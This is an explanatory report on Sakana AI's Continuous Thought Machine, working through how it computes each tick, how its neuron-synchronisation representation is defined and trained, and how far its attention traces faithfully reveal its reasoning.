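# Neuron synchronisation as a representation in Continuous Thought Machines

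## What a Continuous Thought Machine is and what is claimed for it

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) is a recurrent neural network that Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, published in May 2025. It processes the same input, such as a photograph or a maze, over a number of internal steps, or ticks, and produces a provisional answer at every tick. The main experiments used 50 ticks for photographs and 75 for mazes.

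Two features set the CTM apart from other networks that work in repeated steps. Each neuron has its own small network, which computes the neuron's next value from a record of the signals it recently received. And the CTM computes its answer from synchronisation, a measure of how pairs of neurons have been active together over the ticks so far, rather than directly from the neurons' current values. Synchronisation also determines which parts of the input the network draws on next, and an observer can plot these parts tick by tick. On a maze, the plotted path appears to follow the route from start to finish. Sakana presents such plots as a view of the network's reasoning. The rest of this report examines how far the evidence supports that claim and how much synchronisation contributes.

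### Neurons, recurrence and attention

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and −3 give a sum of −2. A common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation is 0. A neural network consists of many such neurons, with the activations of some serving as inputs to others. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the right answers. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to solve its task, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

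In a feed-forward network, signals run once from input to output. A recurrent network feeds its activations at one step back in at the next, and so carries a memory of what has happened. Usually the steps follow the order of the data: one word of a sentence at a time, or one frame of a film. The CTM's ticks have no such link to the data, and a still image gets 50 of them. (Earlier networks also had internal steps of this kind, as the CTM's authors acknowledge.)

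The standard recurrent network for comparisons is the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM keeps a second set of numbers, called memory cells, alongside its activations. Learned "gates" set how much of each cell the network erases, overwrites and passes on at every step, so information can survive over many steps where a simpler recurrent network would lose it. An LSTM can run over internal ticks just as the CTM does. Unlike the CTM, it computes its answer at each tick from the neurons' values at that tick alone, so it uses a snapshot representation.

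The CTM takes in an image through attention. A separate network, the backbone, first converts the image into a grid of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that describes one patch and some of its surroundings. In the CTM's photograph experiments, the backbone is a ResNet, a widely used image network, which turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. The CTM then uses learned weights to derive two more lists from each token, a key and a value.

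At every tick the CTM computes another list of numbers, the query. Multiplying the query with a key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for how well the two match. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output of attention is the average of the tokens' values under those weights. The CTM for photographs does this in sixteen parallel "heads", each with its own query.

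Each attention weight belongs to a place in the image, so researchers can lay the weights over the picture as a heat map. The sequence of places over the ticks is the attention trace. An attention weight measures only how much of a token's value went into the average, not how the rest of the network used that average.

### Where the CTM came from

Luke Darlow, Ciaran Regan, Sebastian Risi, Jeffrey Seely and Llion Jones developed the CTM at Sakana AI, a startup that, according to The Decoder, launched in 2023. Regan also worked at the University of Tsukuba and Risi at the IT University of Copenhagen. Jones co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the form of attention the CTM uses.

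Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) first described the network in a technical report, *Continuous Thought Machines*, dated 12 May 2025. They released it with the code, trained copies of the network (checkpoints) and a web page where visitors can run the CTM on mazes. Sakana AI's *Continuous Thought Machines* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes a checkpoint for photographs, one for large mazes, and maze sets in four sizes. Anyone with the checkpoints can run the network on new inputs, or interfere with it while it runs, without having to train it first.

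According to the technical report, the team first used a snapshot representation and ran into two problems. The neurons' values changed so much from tick to tick that the readout needed smoothing. The network also learned to time its answer to the tick at which training scored it, whereas the team wanted the answer to emerge from the network's own activity. They then switched to synchronisation, which adds up activity over many ticks, and found that it eased both problems. The report includes no measurements of the early attempts, so it doesn't show how large the gain was.

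A shorter paper, also titled *Continuous Thought Machines*, appeared as a spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It concentrates on mazes, photographs and parity (a task about counting signs in a row of numbers) and moves most other experiments to appendices. The ablations in the technical report, experiments that change or remove one component, vary only the number of neurons and the number of ticks. The NeurIPS version also compares the CTM with variants that lack synchronisation or the private neuron networks, which tests much more directly whether synchronisation helps.

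The authors do not claim record results in either text. On ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the CTM's first choice of category was right 72.47% of the time, which Darlow and colleagues describe as not comparable with the state of the art. They say their aim was to introduce the architecture. They also acknowledge that the ticks have to run one after another, which lengthens training, and that the neurons' private networks add parameters.

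### The idea from neuroscience

Biological neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. An ordinary artificial activation represents the rate of those spikes but discards their timing. One tradition in neuroscience holds that the timing also carries information. Neurons that fire in step may mark their signals as belonging together, for instance when they respond to different parts of the same object. In later work Sakana cites Wolf Singer (1999) for this idea, along with Pascal Fries (2005), who proposed that groups of neurons communicate best when their rhythms line up. Darlow and colleagues openly adopt the idea loosely, advocating "borrowing concepts from biology rather than insisting on strict, literal plausibility". They concede that real neurons may have no access to a record of their own past activity of the kind the CTM keeps. The CTM's neurons also emit continuous values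 rather than spikes. The neuroscience therefore explains where the design came from, but only experiments on the artificial network can show whether it works there.

### Three claims

Sakana AI makes strong public claims about the CTM's interpretability. In its announcement, *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*, the company described the network as thinking through problems step by step, "making its reasoning process interpretable and human-like". It also wrote that the attention patterns on photographs "provide a window into the model's reasoning process", and suggested that this could help people find biases and failure modes. The technical report is more careful. Darlow and colleagues credit the CTM with "a natural avenue for interpretation", which is only a starting point, though in their conclusion they also cite its methodical solving of mazes and parity as a sign of greater interpretability.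 They also noticed waves of activity that seem to travel across a map of the neurons, but explicitly declined to assign these any function.

This praise runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that synchronisation is the network's representation, meaning the set of numbers from which it computes its answers and attention queries. Darlow and colleagues write that they use "neural synchronization directly as the latent representation" ("latent" meaning internal to the network). This describes how they built the CTM, and readers can check it against the equations and the code. It is an open question whether the quantity in the equations, a sum of products of activations, measures what a neuroscientist would call synchrony.

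Darlow and colleagues also claim that synchronisation makes the network succeed. In the technical report, they attribute the CTM's lead over its rivals on mazes to neural dynamics and synchronisation, and argue that size cannot explain it because the rivals had more parameters. Other explanations remain, because the CTM differs from an LSTM in more than its readout. The NeurIPS version makes a narrower claim, that the combination of private neuron networks and synchronisation "is key to the success of the CTM". This is weaker than a claim about synchronisation by itself, a difference Sakana AI obscured in its announcement by calling synchronisation the model's "core reasoning mechanism".

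The third claim is that the attention traces show how the network reasons. This claim is independent of the other two, because any recurrent network that sends queries to an image over a series of steps leaves an attention trace, whatever it computes the queries from. The LSTM that the team trained on small photographs, for example, could also attend to the image at each tick. So the traces might be misleading even if synchronisation is essential to the CTM's performance, or they might be good evidence about a network that would do just as well with another readout.

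### Plausible and faithful explanations

A readable trace of a system's computation would let people check how the system reached an answer. They could then catch a system that answers correctly in testing but uses a method that will fail or do harm elsewhere. A trace that only looks right is worse than none, because people will trust a system they have not examined.

Researchers who study explanations of neural networks distinguish between plausible explanations, which look right to a person, and faithful ones, which match what the network actually does. A pupil might copy the answer to a long division from a neighbour and then fill in the working. If every line follows from the one before, a teacher will find the working plausible, but it isn't faithful, because the pupil didn't use it to get the answer. The teacher couldn't detect this by reading the page more closely, but could test for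 it by slipping the neighbour a wrong answer and seeing whether the pupil's answer changes too.

The maze pictures raise the same difficulty. Their line of arrows from start to finish shows attention moving along the correct route. A network that finds its way step by step would produce this line, but so would one that settles much of the route by other means, with attention passing over it at the same time or afterwards. The line resembles how a person solves a maze, which makes the step-by-step account more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a trained network need not work as a person does.

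### The kinds of evidence

The definition of synchronisation provides most of the evidence needed to assess the claim about representation. The formula determines which patterns of activity give a high value and which give a low one, and therefore what information the network can and cannot read from synchronisation.

To test whether synchronisation improves performance, researchers have to train versions of the network that differ in only one component. They also have to repeat each training run with several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, because two runs of the same network can reach quite different accuracies.

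There are three kinds of evidence about the attention traces, and pictures of single runs are the weakest. These pictures, which are what most people have seen of the CTM, show that the network can behave in a certain way on a given input, but not how often it does, especially if somebody picked the examples. Statistics over many inputs show whether attention regularly moves through the data in a certain order, and whether the answer improves as it does. But even a regular pattern may run alongside the computation without being part of it. The most direct test of faithfulness is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the attention or the synchronisation values in the middle of a run and observes whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

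## How the network computes one tick

A CTM starts each tick with two lists of numbers. The post-activations are the values its neurons produced at the end of the previous tick, and the attention output carries information from the image. From these lists it computes new post-activations and updates its synchronisation values. It then uses the synchronisation values to make a prediction and to form an attention query, which produces the attention output for the next tick. The equations for this loop are the same in the technical report and the NeurIPS version. The network sizes below come from the report's appendices.

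D is the number of neurons, which is 4,096 in the network for photographs, 2,048 in the one for mazes and 1,024 in the one for parity. At tick t, z(t) denotes the D post-activations and o(t) the attention output.

No earlier tick supplies z(1), so Darlow and colleagues treat it as a set of parameters trained along with the weights. Every input starts from the same z(1), so the first attention query is identical for all images, as Hannagan (2026) explains in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, an independent analysis of the released photograph checkpoint. Attention first lands in different places on two photographs only because their keys differ.

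### The synapse model

The first operation in the tick mixes the neurons' signals:

a(t) = f( z(t), o(t) )

Here f is the synapse model and a(t) is the list of D pre-activations, one for each neuron. In the photograph network, f joins 4,096 post-activations and 1,024 numbers from attention into one list of 5,120, and turns this into 4,096 pre-activations. Any neuron's pre-activation can depend on every other neuron's last value. As Hannagan notes, neurons exchange information nowhere else in the tick. (They also affect one another by steering attention, but the result of that has to pass through the synapse model too.)

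For photographs and mazes, the synapse model is shaped like a U-Net. Its layers shrink in equal steps until one is 16 numbers wide, then widen again. Skip connections carry each narrowing layer's values to the widening layer of the same size, which preserves detail that would not fit through the narrowest layer. Both networks have a synapse depth of 16, with eight layers down and eight up. Darlow and colleagues found that this shape performed best, and take this as a sign that the mixing step benefits from depth. Other tasks use simpler versions. A shallow network is enough for parity, and the reinforcement-learning experiments use two layers because the CTM with one layer consistently did worse than an LSTM on a navigation task.

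The synapse model in the released photograph checkpoint may not match the published description. Hannagan describes it as a single gated layer, but the appendix of the technical report gives a depth of 16. Sakana AI's code, in a third-party copy on Hugging Face, supports both designs. A depth setting of 1 gives one gated layer, and any higher setting gives a U-Net. Hannagan measured an accuracy of 72% on a thousand images, about the figure Sakana published, so the discrepancy probably matters little for accuracy. It matters more for anyone applying findings about the checkpoint's internal workings to the network in the report.

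### A private network for every neuron

In an ordinary network, the pre-activation would now go through a simple function such as the ReLU, the same one for every neuron. The CTM instead keeps the last M pre-activations of each neuron:

A(t) = ( a(t − M + 1), …, a(t) )

The pre-activation history is a table with D rows and M columns. Each tick adds a column of new pre-activations and removes the oldest column. Darlow and colleagues found that values of M between about 10 and 100 worked well, and used 25 for both photographs and mazes. The table initially holds learned starting values. When M is 25, the last of these drops out at tick 25, halfway through the 50 ticks used for a photograph.

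The neuron-level model then computes the neuron's next value from its own row:

zᵢ(t + 1) = gᵢ( Aᵢ(t) )

The design is distinctive because each neuron i has its own weights, as the subscript on g indicates, and these apply only to its own history. As a simplified example, suppose M = 3 and two neurons have both received the signals 1, 2 and 6. One has learned the weights 0, −1 and 1, so it computes 6 − 2 = 4, the latest change in its signal. The other has learned a weight of one third for each entry, so it computes 3, the average. Two neurons with the same input can therefore behave quite differently over time. A real neuron-level model also has a hidden layer of H units, so it can respond to more complicated patterns than a weighted sum can.

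All these private networks cost parameters. Leaving out small constants, the number is

D × (M × H + H)

because each neuron needs M × H weights to reach its hidden layer and H more to get from there to a single output. For photographs, with H = 64, this comes to 4,096 × 1,664, or about 6.8 million. For mazes, with H = 32, it is about 1.7 million in a network of 32 million parameters.

In Sakana AI's implementation, both layers of a neuron-level model are gated. For each number it passes on, a layer computes two numbers, maps one to a value between 0 and 1, and multiplies the other by that value. This doubles the weights in both layers, so the maze network would have about 3.4 million parameters in its neuron-level models, roughly a tenth of its total.

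After training, the neurons in the photograph checkpoint still respond mostly to older signals. Hannagan measured how strongly they respond to each of the 25 entries in their history. Before training, all entries counted equally. Afterwards, the newest entry had 2.6 times an equal share, or about a tenth of the total.

### Synchronisation as a sum of products

The network now has a new set of post-activations, which it adds to a second history:

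Z(t) = ( z(1), z(2), …, z(t) )

This history has no fixed length. It grows by one column per tick and covers the whole run, whereas the table of pre-activations covers only the last M ticks. In its basic form, synchronisation is the inner product of two neurons' rows in this history. The network multiplies the two neurons' values at tick 1, does the same at every later tick, and adds up the products. In matrix notation, for all pairs at once,

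S(t) = Z(t) · Z(t)ᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The result is a table of D rows and D columns with one entry for each pair of neurons. Products are large when both neurons have large values of the same sign at the same tick.

Darlow and colleagues make two changes to this sum. The first lets recent ticks count for more than old ones. At tick t, the product from an earlier tick τ receives the weight

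w(τ) = e^(−rᵢⱼ · (t − τ))

where rᵢⱼ is the decay rate of the pair. A rate of 0 gives every tick a weight of 1. At a rate of 0.69 the weight halves with each tick further back: 1 for the current tick, 0.5 for the one before, then 0.25. Every pair has its own rate. All of them start at 0, and training can raise them.

After training, only 3 of the 8,196 pairs that feed the prediction in the photograph network had a decay of any importance, compared with about 3% of pairs in the maze network. The team interprets this difference as a sign that tasks with clear sequential steps favour giving more weight to recent ticks. Hannagan also found that the decay rates in the released photograph checkpoint were negligible over 50 ticks. Synchronisation in the photograph network is therefore almost exactly an unweighted sum over the neurons' activity since the first tick, and the same is true of most pairs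 in the maze network.

The other change keeps the sum from growing too large. The network divides it by the square root of the total weight:

Sᵢⱼ(t) = ( Σ w(τ) · zᵢ(τ) · zⱼ(τ) ) / √( Σ w(τ) )

Both sums run over all ticks from 1 to t. Without decay, the total weight is t, so the network divides by √t. When the products of two neurons' outputs fluctuate randomly around zero, their sum typically grows in proportion to √t, so dividing by √t keeps it at about the same size throughout the run. The attention formula contains a square root for the same reason. Steady joint activity still builds up. If two neurons both emit 1 at every tick, their synchronisation is 4/√4 = 2 at tick 4 and 49/√49 = 7 at tick 49.

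Hannagan writes the formula with t in place of √t, which makes synchronisation a true average and would keep the value for the two steady neurons at 1. Sakana AI's code uses √t. Without decay, the two versions differ by a factor of √t for every pair, so they rank the pairs in the same order at any given tick. Because this factor grows over the run, the choice of version affects how sharply a given set of output weights would separate the classes at late ticks.

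### Which pairs the network uses

D neurons form D × (D + 1)/2 different pairs, counting each neuron's pairing with itself. The photograph network has about 8.4 million pairs. A prediction over a thousand categories needs one weight for each combination of pair and category, so a readout from all pairs would need 8.4 billion weights, far more than the rest of the network. The CTM therefore uses only a small selection of pairs. The photograph network draws 8,196 pairs at random, about one in a thousand, for its predictions, which reduces the readout to 8.2 million weights.

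The network selects the neuron pairs at random once, before training, and stores the selection with the model. The selection has to stay fixed because each readout weight is learned for a particular pair, and drawing new pairs later would apply that weight to an unrelated pair. Training can still make a fixed random selection useful by changing what the selected neurons do.

A separate selection of 2,048 pairs serves attention. Two learned matrices, W_out and W_in, convert the two selections into a prediction and a query:

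y(t) = W_out · S_out(t)

q(t) = W_in · S_action(t)

S_out(t) is the list of synchronisation values for the output pairs, and S_action(t) is the list for the pairs that control attention. Using two selections of pairs lets the network adapt one list to giving the answer and the other to choosing what to take from the image next. The numbers in y(t) are scores for the possible answers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

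How much of the network these selections cover depends on the task. Hannagan counted that a neuron in the photograph checkpoint belongs to four output pairs on average and that 98% of neurons belong to at least one, about what random drawing should produce. The maze network instead uses dense pairing, which takes 32 neurons for the output and another 32 for attention and forms every possible pair within each group, giving 528 pairs per group. From the 528 output values the network computes 500 scores, one for each of five possible moves at each of 100 steps along the route. Only 64 of the maze network's 2,048 neurons therefore directly affect its answers or its attention, and the rest contribute only by influencing those 64 through the synapse model. The code uses the first 32 and last 32 neurons in the list as the two groups, which is as arbitrary as a random draw because neurons have no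 meaningful order before training.

For parity, the team used an intermediate scheme called semi-dense pairing, which takes the left neuron of each pair from one group and the right neuron from another. This involves about twice as many neurons as dense pairing.

The photograph network also reserves 32 places in each selection for neurons paired with themselves. These pairs let it recover a snapshot representation. If a pair's decay rate were very high, only the current tick would count, and the pair's synchronisation would be the square of the neuron's current value. (The technical report describes this rate as "very small", but the report's formula requires a large one.) Training left nearly all the decay rates close to zero, so the network evidently made little use of this option.

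### From the query back to the next tick

The query q(t) now goes to the attention mechanism, which returns the attention output:

o(t) = Attention( q(t), tokens )

The network joins o(t) to the latest post-activations, and the synapse model takes both as input at the next tick. The backbone runs only once per image, so over 50 ticks the network draws 50 different mixtures from the same tokens. In these CTMs, synchronisation affects the neurons' later activity only through the query. The prediction y(t) doesn't feed back into the network.

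Some tasks need no attention mechanism. To sort thirty numbers, the CTM receives all thirty directly at every tick, in place of the attention output. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, where the CTM balances a pole or moves through a set of rooms, a small network processes each observation and its output enters in the same place. Setting the number of attention heads to zero in the code removes the attention mechanism. These versions have no attention trace, and they use synchronisation only to produce outputs, so it does not affect what the neurons do next. The reinforcement-learning version also computes synchronisation over only the last M ticks, because its histories could otherwise grow to thousands of ticks.

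### An example with three neurons

Suppose that a network has three neurons, i, j and k, and that over four ticks they emit these values:

- i: 1, 0, 1, 0
- j: 1, 0, 1, 0
- k: 0, 1, 0, 1

There is no decay, and the network uses two output pairs, (i, j) and (i, k). For (i, j), the products at the four ticks are 1, 0, 1 and 0. They add up to 2, and dividing by √4 gives a synchronisation of 1. Neurons i and k are never active at the same tick, so their products and synchronisation are all 0, even though they alternate regularly.

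Now let the network choose between two classes, A and B. Its output matrix has one row of weights per class:

| | Weight for (i, j) | Weight for (i, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2 | −1 |
| Class B | −1 | 2 |

The score for A is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, and the score for B is (−1) × 1 + 2 × 0 = −1. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. If neuron i had emitted the same values but been active together with k and never with j, the synchronisation values would have been 0 and 1, and the network would have given B the probability of about 0.95.

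A decay rate of 0.69 would give ticks 1 to 4 weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The products from ticks 1 and 3 would then contribute 0.625 and the normalising term would be √1.875, or about 1.37, so the synchronisation of (i, j) would fall from 1 to about 0.46.

### Running totals instead of a stored history

The formula seems to require the network to keep every past value of every neuron and to go through all of them again at each tick. Darlow and colleagues avoid this by keeping two running totals for each selected pair. One, α, is the weighted sum of products, and the other, β, is the sum of the weights. At the first tick α is the product of the two neurons' values and β is 1. After that,

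α(t + 1) = e^(−r) · α(t) + zᵢ(t + 1) · zⱼ(t + 1)

β(t + 1) = e^(−r) · β(t) + 1

and the synchronisation is α/√β. Multiplying the old total by e^(−r) makes every past product one tick older in a single operation. The results are exactly those of the full formula. Per pair, the work is the same at tick 50 as at tick 2, and the photograph network has to carry forward about 20,000 totals for its selected pairs instead of the 204,800 post-activations of a complete run.

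The table below shows how the totals for the example pair (i, j) change at each tick. The last two columns give the probability that the network assigns to class A and the network's certainty.

| Tick | Product | α | β | Synchronisation | Probability of A | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
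| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The running totals also limit what the network can remember. Once a signal is more than M ticks old, it leaves the table of pre-activations and survives only as part of a total, or if the neurons keep passing it on through the synapse model. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, a later paper from Sakana AI, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) call the table the network's short-term memory and argue that the CTM has no lasting store. They tested several networks on reproducing a sequence of 100 vectors, each containing ten random numbers between −1 and 1. The CTM's mean squared error was 0.31. A network that always output 0 would score about 0.33, so the CTM had retained almost nothing. Three networks with dedicated memories, including the team's proposed successor to the CTM, stayed below 0.05. The team had an interest in showing that the older design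 did poorly, but a score near 0.33 would be expected from a network with only a short window and a set of sums.

### How training uses the ticks

The CTM makes a prediction at every tick, and training must reduce these predictions to a single measure of error, the loss. The loss uses the predictions from two ticks, chosen separately for each input so that the network doesn't learn to time its answer to one fixed tick.

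For every tick the training procedure first computes the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. It is 0 if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The procedure also computes the certainty:

C(t) = 1 − H(t) / log(number of classes)

H(t) is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ p · log p over all classes, which is highest when every class is equally probable. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of classes scales it to between 0 and 1. The certainty is one minus this scaled entropy, so it is 0 when the prediction is spread evenly over all classes and 1 when all the probability is on one class. It measures only how concentrated the prediction is, so a network can be highly certain and still wrong.

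The loss for one input is the average of the cross-entropy at two ticks:

L = ( L(t₁) + L(t₂) ) / 2

where t₁ is the tick with the lowest cross-entropy and t₂ the tick with the highest certainty. In the example, if A is the right answer, both are tick 3, and the loss is only 0.03. If B is right, they come apart. The network came closest to the truth at tick 2, when it gave B a probability of 0.11, for a cross-entropy of 2.23. It was most certain at tick 3, where the cross-entropy is 3.49. The loss is the average, 2.86. Training then changes the weights so that the prediction at tick 2 improves further and the network is less confidently wrong at tick 3. Darlow and colleagues give these as the purposes of the two terms: one improves the network's best prediction, and the other brings certainty into line with correctness. They need the second because nobody can identify the tick of lowest loss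 without knowing the answer. On a new image, the tick of highest certainty has to serve as the guide.

The other ticks contribute no loss of their own, but training still affects them because later ticks depend on earlier ones. For example, the synchronisation at tick 3 includes the products from ticks 1 and 2, and the neurons' values at tick 3 depend on their earlier values. The loss has no term for synchronisation or for where attention should go, so training changes both only so far as this improves the scored predictions.

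This scheme differs for some tasks. The maze network is scored on a stretch of the route that lengthens as the network learns. The sorting network has to output its answer as a sequence over the ticks, so it is trained with connectionist temporal classification, a loss designed for sequences.

Because t₁ and t₂ can fall at any tick, an easy image can have its answer scored at tick 5 and a hard one at tick 40. Darlow and colleagues call this "native adaptive computation", in contrast to networks with a separate component that learns when to stop. The CTM still runs all 50 ticks on every photograph because, as Hannagan points out, the number of ticks is fixed in advance and the network has no mechanism for halting. An observer then takes the prediction from the most certain tick. To save computation, a user has to add a stopping rule, such as ending the run once certainty passes 0.8. Training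 makes such a rule workable by encouraging the network to be certain only when it is right.

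## What the synchronisation value measures

A synchronisation value is a scaled sum of products of two neurons' activations. This is simpler than a measure of whether the neurons are active in step, which the name suggests. The examples below show what information the value does and does not give the network. Darlow and colleagues do not work through these examples in the technical report, but readers can check them against the formula.

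### Joint activity rather than correlation

The correlation coefficient is the standard measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it for two neurons, one subtracts each neuron's average from its values, multiplies the remainders tick by tick and averages the products. Dividing by the two neurons' standard deviations then puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. The CTM leaves out the subtraction and the scaling, so the synchronisation value also depends on each neuron's average level and how much its values vary.

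The table compares the two measures over four ticks, without decay.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Synchronisation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | undefined |
| 3, 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 9 | 1 |

Two neurons that never change have a synchronisation of 2, twice that of the pair that switches on and off together, but their correlation is undefined because neither varies. Tripling the values of the pair that switches together multiplies its synchronisation by nine and leaves its correlation at 1. Related neurons can also have a synchronisation of 0, as the perfectly alternating pair does.

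Without decay, the value splits exactly into two parts:

Sᵢⱼ(t) = √t × ( mᵢ · mⱼ + cᵢⱼ )

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the neurons' averages over the ticks so far, and cᵢⱼ is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from those averages. Only the covariance depends on whether the neurons vary together. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 0) = 2 for the constant pair, 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1 for the pair in step, and 2 × (0.25 − 0.25) = 0 for the alternating pair.

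The CTM can use synchronisation to store information unrelated to synchrony. If one neuron always emits 1, its synchronisation with any other neuron is the sum of the other neuron's values, divided by √t. This is a running total of ordinary activity, which any recurrent network could keep. A running total also changes more smoothly than the values themselves, so the stability that the team gained by switching from a snapshot representation to synchronisation may have come partly from the summing.

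Regan and colleagues loosely call the synchronisation value "pairwise temporal correlations". Sensorimotor AI's *Continuous Thought Machines and how to think about thought* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Darlow, correctly describes it as a weighted dot product. Hannagan calls it a second moment, the statistical term for an average of products calculated without subtracting the means.

The word "synchronisation" fits best when neurons oscillate around zero. The average product of two sine waves with the same frequency and an amplitude of 1 is half the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.5 if they are in step, 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart and −0.5 if they are opposed. CTM neurons can emit negative values, and Darlow and colleagues observed periodic activity in some of them, so the measure may often behave like this. Even then, a steady lag of a quarter of a cycle gives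 0, the same as no relationship, although neuroscientists commonly count such a lag as a form of synchrony. Anyone with a released checkpoint could compute the two parts of the formula separately to find out how much of a trained network's output depends on each.

### What multiplication adds and loses

Multiplying two neurons' values lets the readout tell whether their signs match, an ability that has nothing to do with time. Suppose the right answer is A when the signs match and B when they differ. If each neuron's value is either 1 or −1, the product is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a single weight on the product is enough. No weighted sum of the two values can separate A from B. Whatever the weights, the sum has the same average over the two cases with matching signs as over the two with opposite signs, so no threshold separates them.

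Replacing synchronisation with a plain snapshot removes both the products and the sum over ticks, so either loss could explain a drop in accuracy. A snapshot of products, which multiplies each selected pair's values at the current tick only, would separate the two effects. The distinction could matter especially for parity, where the answer is the sign of a product.

Most of the information about an image's class is evidently present in the photograph network before any pattern over time can form, and much of it comes from the backbone. Hannagan trained simple classifiers to identify which of 50 classes an image belonged to from different sets of the network's internal values. At the first tick, when there is almost nothing to add up, the synchronisation values for the output pairs and the neurons' current values both gave an accuracy of 79%. The average of the image tokens gave 75%, and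 guessing would give 2%. Hannagan had only about 40 training images per class, so the classifiers probably understate what each set contains.

Products also lose information about sign, because the product of two neurons' values stays the same when both change sign. If every neuron flipped sign at some tick, no synchronisation value would change. A neuron paired with itself contributes only its square, so a self-pair with a very high decay rate recovers the size of the neuron's current value but not its sign.

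In the technical report, Darlow and colleagues cite the number of neuron pairs as another strength because it provides a large representation space "at no additional cost". But the photograph network's 8.4 million possible synchronisation values can't vary independently. At tick 1, they are all products of the same 4,096 values, and after 50 ticks they still all derive from 204,800 values.

The same limit applies to the maze network, whose 528 output values come from 32 neurons. Without decay, the values contain at most 32 independent numbers at tick 1 and 63 at tick 2, and they can all vary independently only from tick 32 onwards. Synchronisation puts the neurons' histories in a form that a simple readout can use, but it adds no information to them. Hannagan studies the neurons' values directly because, as he notes, synchronisation follows deterministically from their histories.

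### How much the order of the ticks matters

If a pair's decay rate is zero, shuffling the ticks of a run while keeping both neurons' values together does not change their synchronisation, because a sum is the same in any order. The pair with the products 1, 0, 1, 0 would also have a synchronisation of 1 if the products were 1, 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1, 1. The value changes only if the neurons shift relative to each other, so that they are no longer active at the same ticks.

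Synchronisation measures which neurons were active at the same tick, but not when this happened or what came before it. Suppose one pair of neurons is active while the network attends to an animal's head, and another pair while it attends to the tail. At the end of the run, each pair's synchronisation is the same whether the network attended to the head or the tail first.

With a positive decay rate, the order of the products affects the synchronisation value. At the rate of 0.69 from the example with three neurons, the products 1, 0, 1, 0 gave a synchronisation of 0.46. The products 0, 1, 0, 1 give 0.91, because the same amount of joint activity came one tick later. Much smaller rates would also matter over a full run. At a rate of 0.014, the first of 50 ticks has half the weight of the last.

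After training, almost no pairs in the photograph network and only about 3% in the maze network had a meaningful decay rate, though Darlow and colleagues don't state what rate counts as meaningful. The order of the ticks can therefore have almost no direct effect on the photograph network's answer. The effect is less clear for mazes, because the readout could give those few pairs large weights. Setting their decay rates to zero in the trained maze network and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how much the network depends on decay.

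Because decay is rare, nearly all the pairs in the trained photograph network have the same time scale, which is the whole run. This also qualifies two claims about the design, although the formula allows both. Sensorimotor AI reports that the decay rates let different pairs cover different time scales, and Darlow and colleagues suggest that synchronisation can capture events at any number of resolutions.

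In the introduction to the technical report, Darlow and colleagues call the "precise timing" of neural activity crucial, and in the abstract of the NeurIPS version they say that the CTM reintroduces timing "as a foundational element". But near the end of the technical report they describe synchronisation as "time-independent" and count this as an advantage, because a snapshot representation had let the network learn exactly when to answer. These statements are compatible if "timing" means coincidence, but they conflict if it means the order of events or the moment they happen, which is how many readers would understand "precise timing".

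The rest of the CTM does respond to order. Each neuron-level model processes its last 25 signals in sequence and can produce a high value only when its signal has risen and then fallen. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that the CTM uses timing information "at the neuron level", which describes this part of the network well. If a neuron became active only when the head came before the tail, the synchronisation value would reflect that order because of what the neuron computed. A simple average of the neuron's activity would reflect it too.

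Summing the products over the whole run also makes the values slow to change. If a pair's product is 1 for the first 25 ticks and −1 from then on, its synchronisation returns to zero only at tick 50. This steadies the predictions, but the network needs strong or prolonged activity to reverse an early mistake. Darlow and colleagues introduced the decay rates because late ticks might otherwise have too little influence, but the trained networks hardly used them.

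### Certainty that grows without new evidence

Without decay, if two neurons' joint activity stays steady, their synchronisation still grows in proportion to √t. If this happens for all pairs, the differences between the class scores grow at the same rate.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and A leads B by 0.5 at tick 1. The softmax function turns this lead into a probability of 0.62 for A. If the neurons then repeat the same activity, with no new evidence entering the network, the lead grows to 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5, at tick 50. The probability of A rises from 0.62 to 0.97, and the certainty rises from 0.04 to 0.81. A user who stops the run once certainty reaches 0.8 would stop it at tick 48.

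This growth can't be justified as accumulating evidence when the neurons simply persist in the same state. The ticks are far from independent, because they all draw on the same image tokens and a neuron's activity at one tick depends heavily on the tick before. If each tick supplied an independent clue of equal strength, the lead in the scores ought to grow in proportion to t, reaching 25 at tick 50, and growth by √t would be cautious. A steady signal also grows after the division, while random fluctuations stay about the same size.

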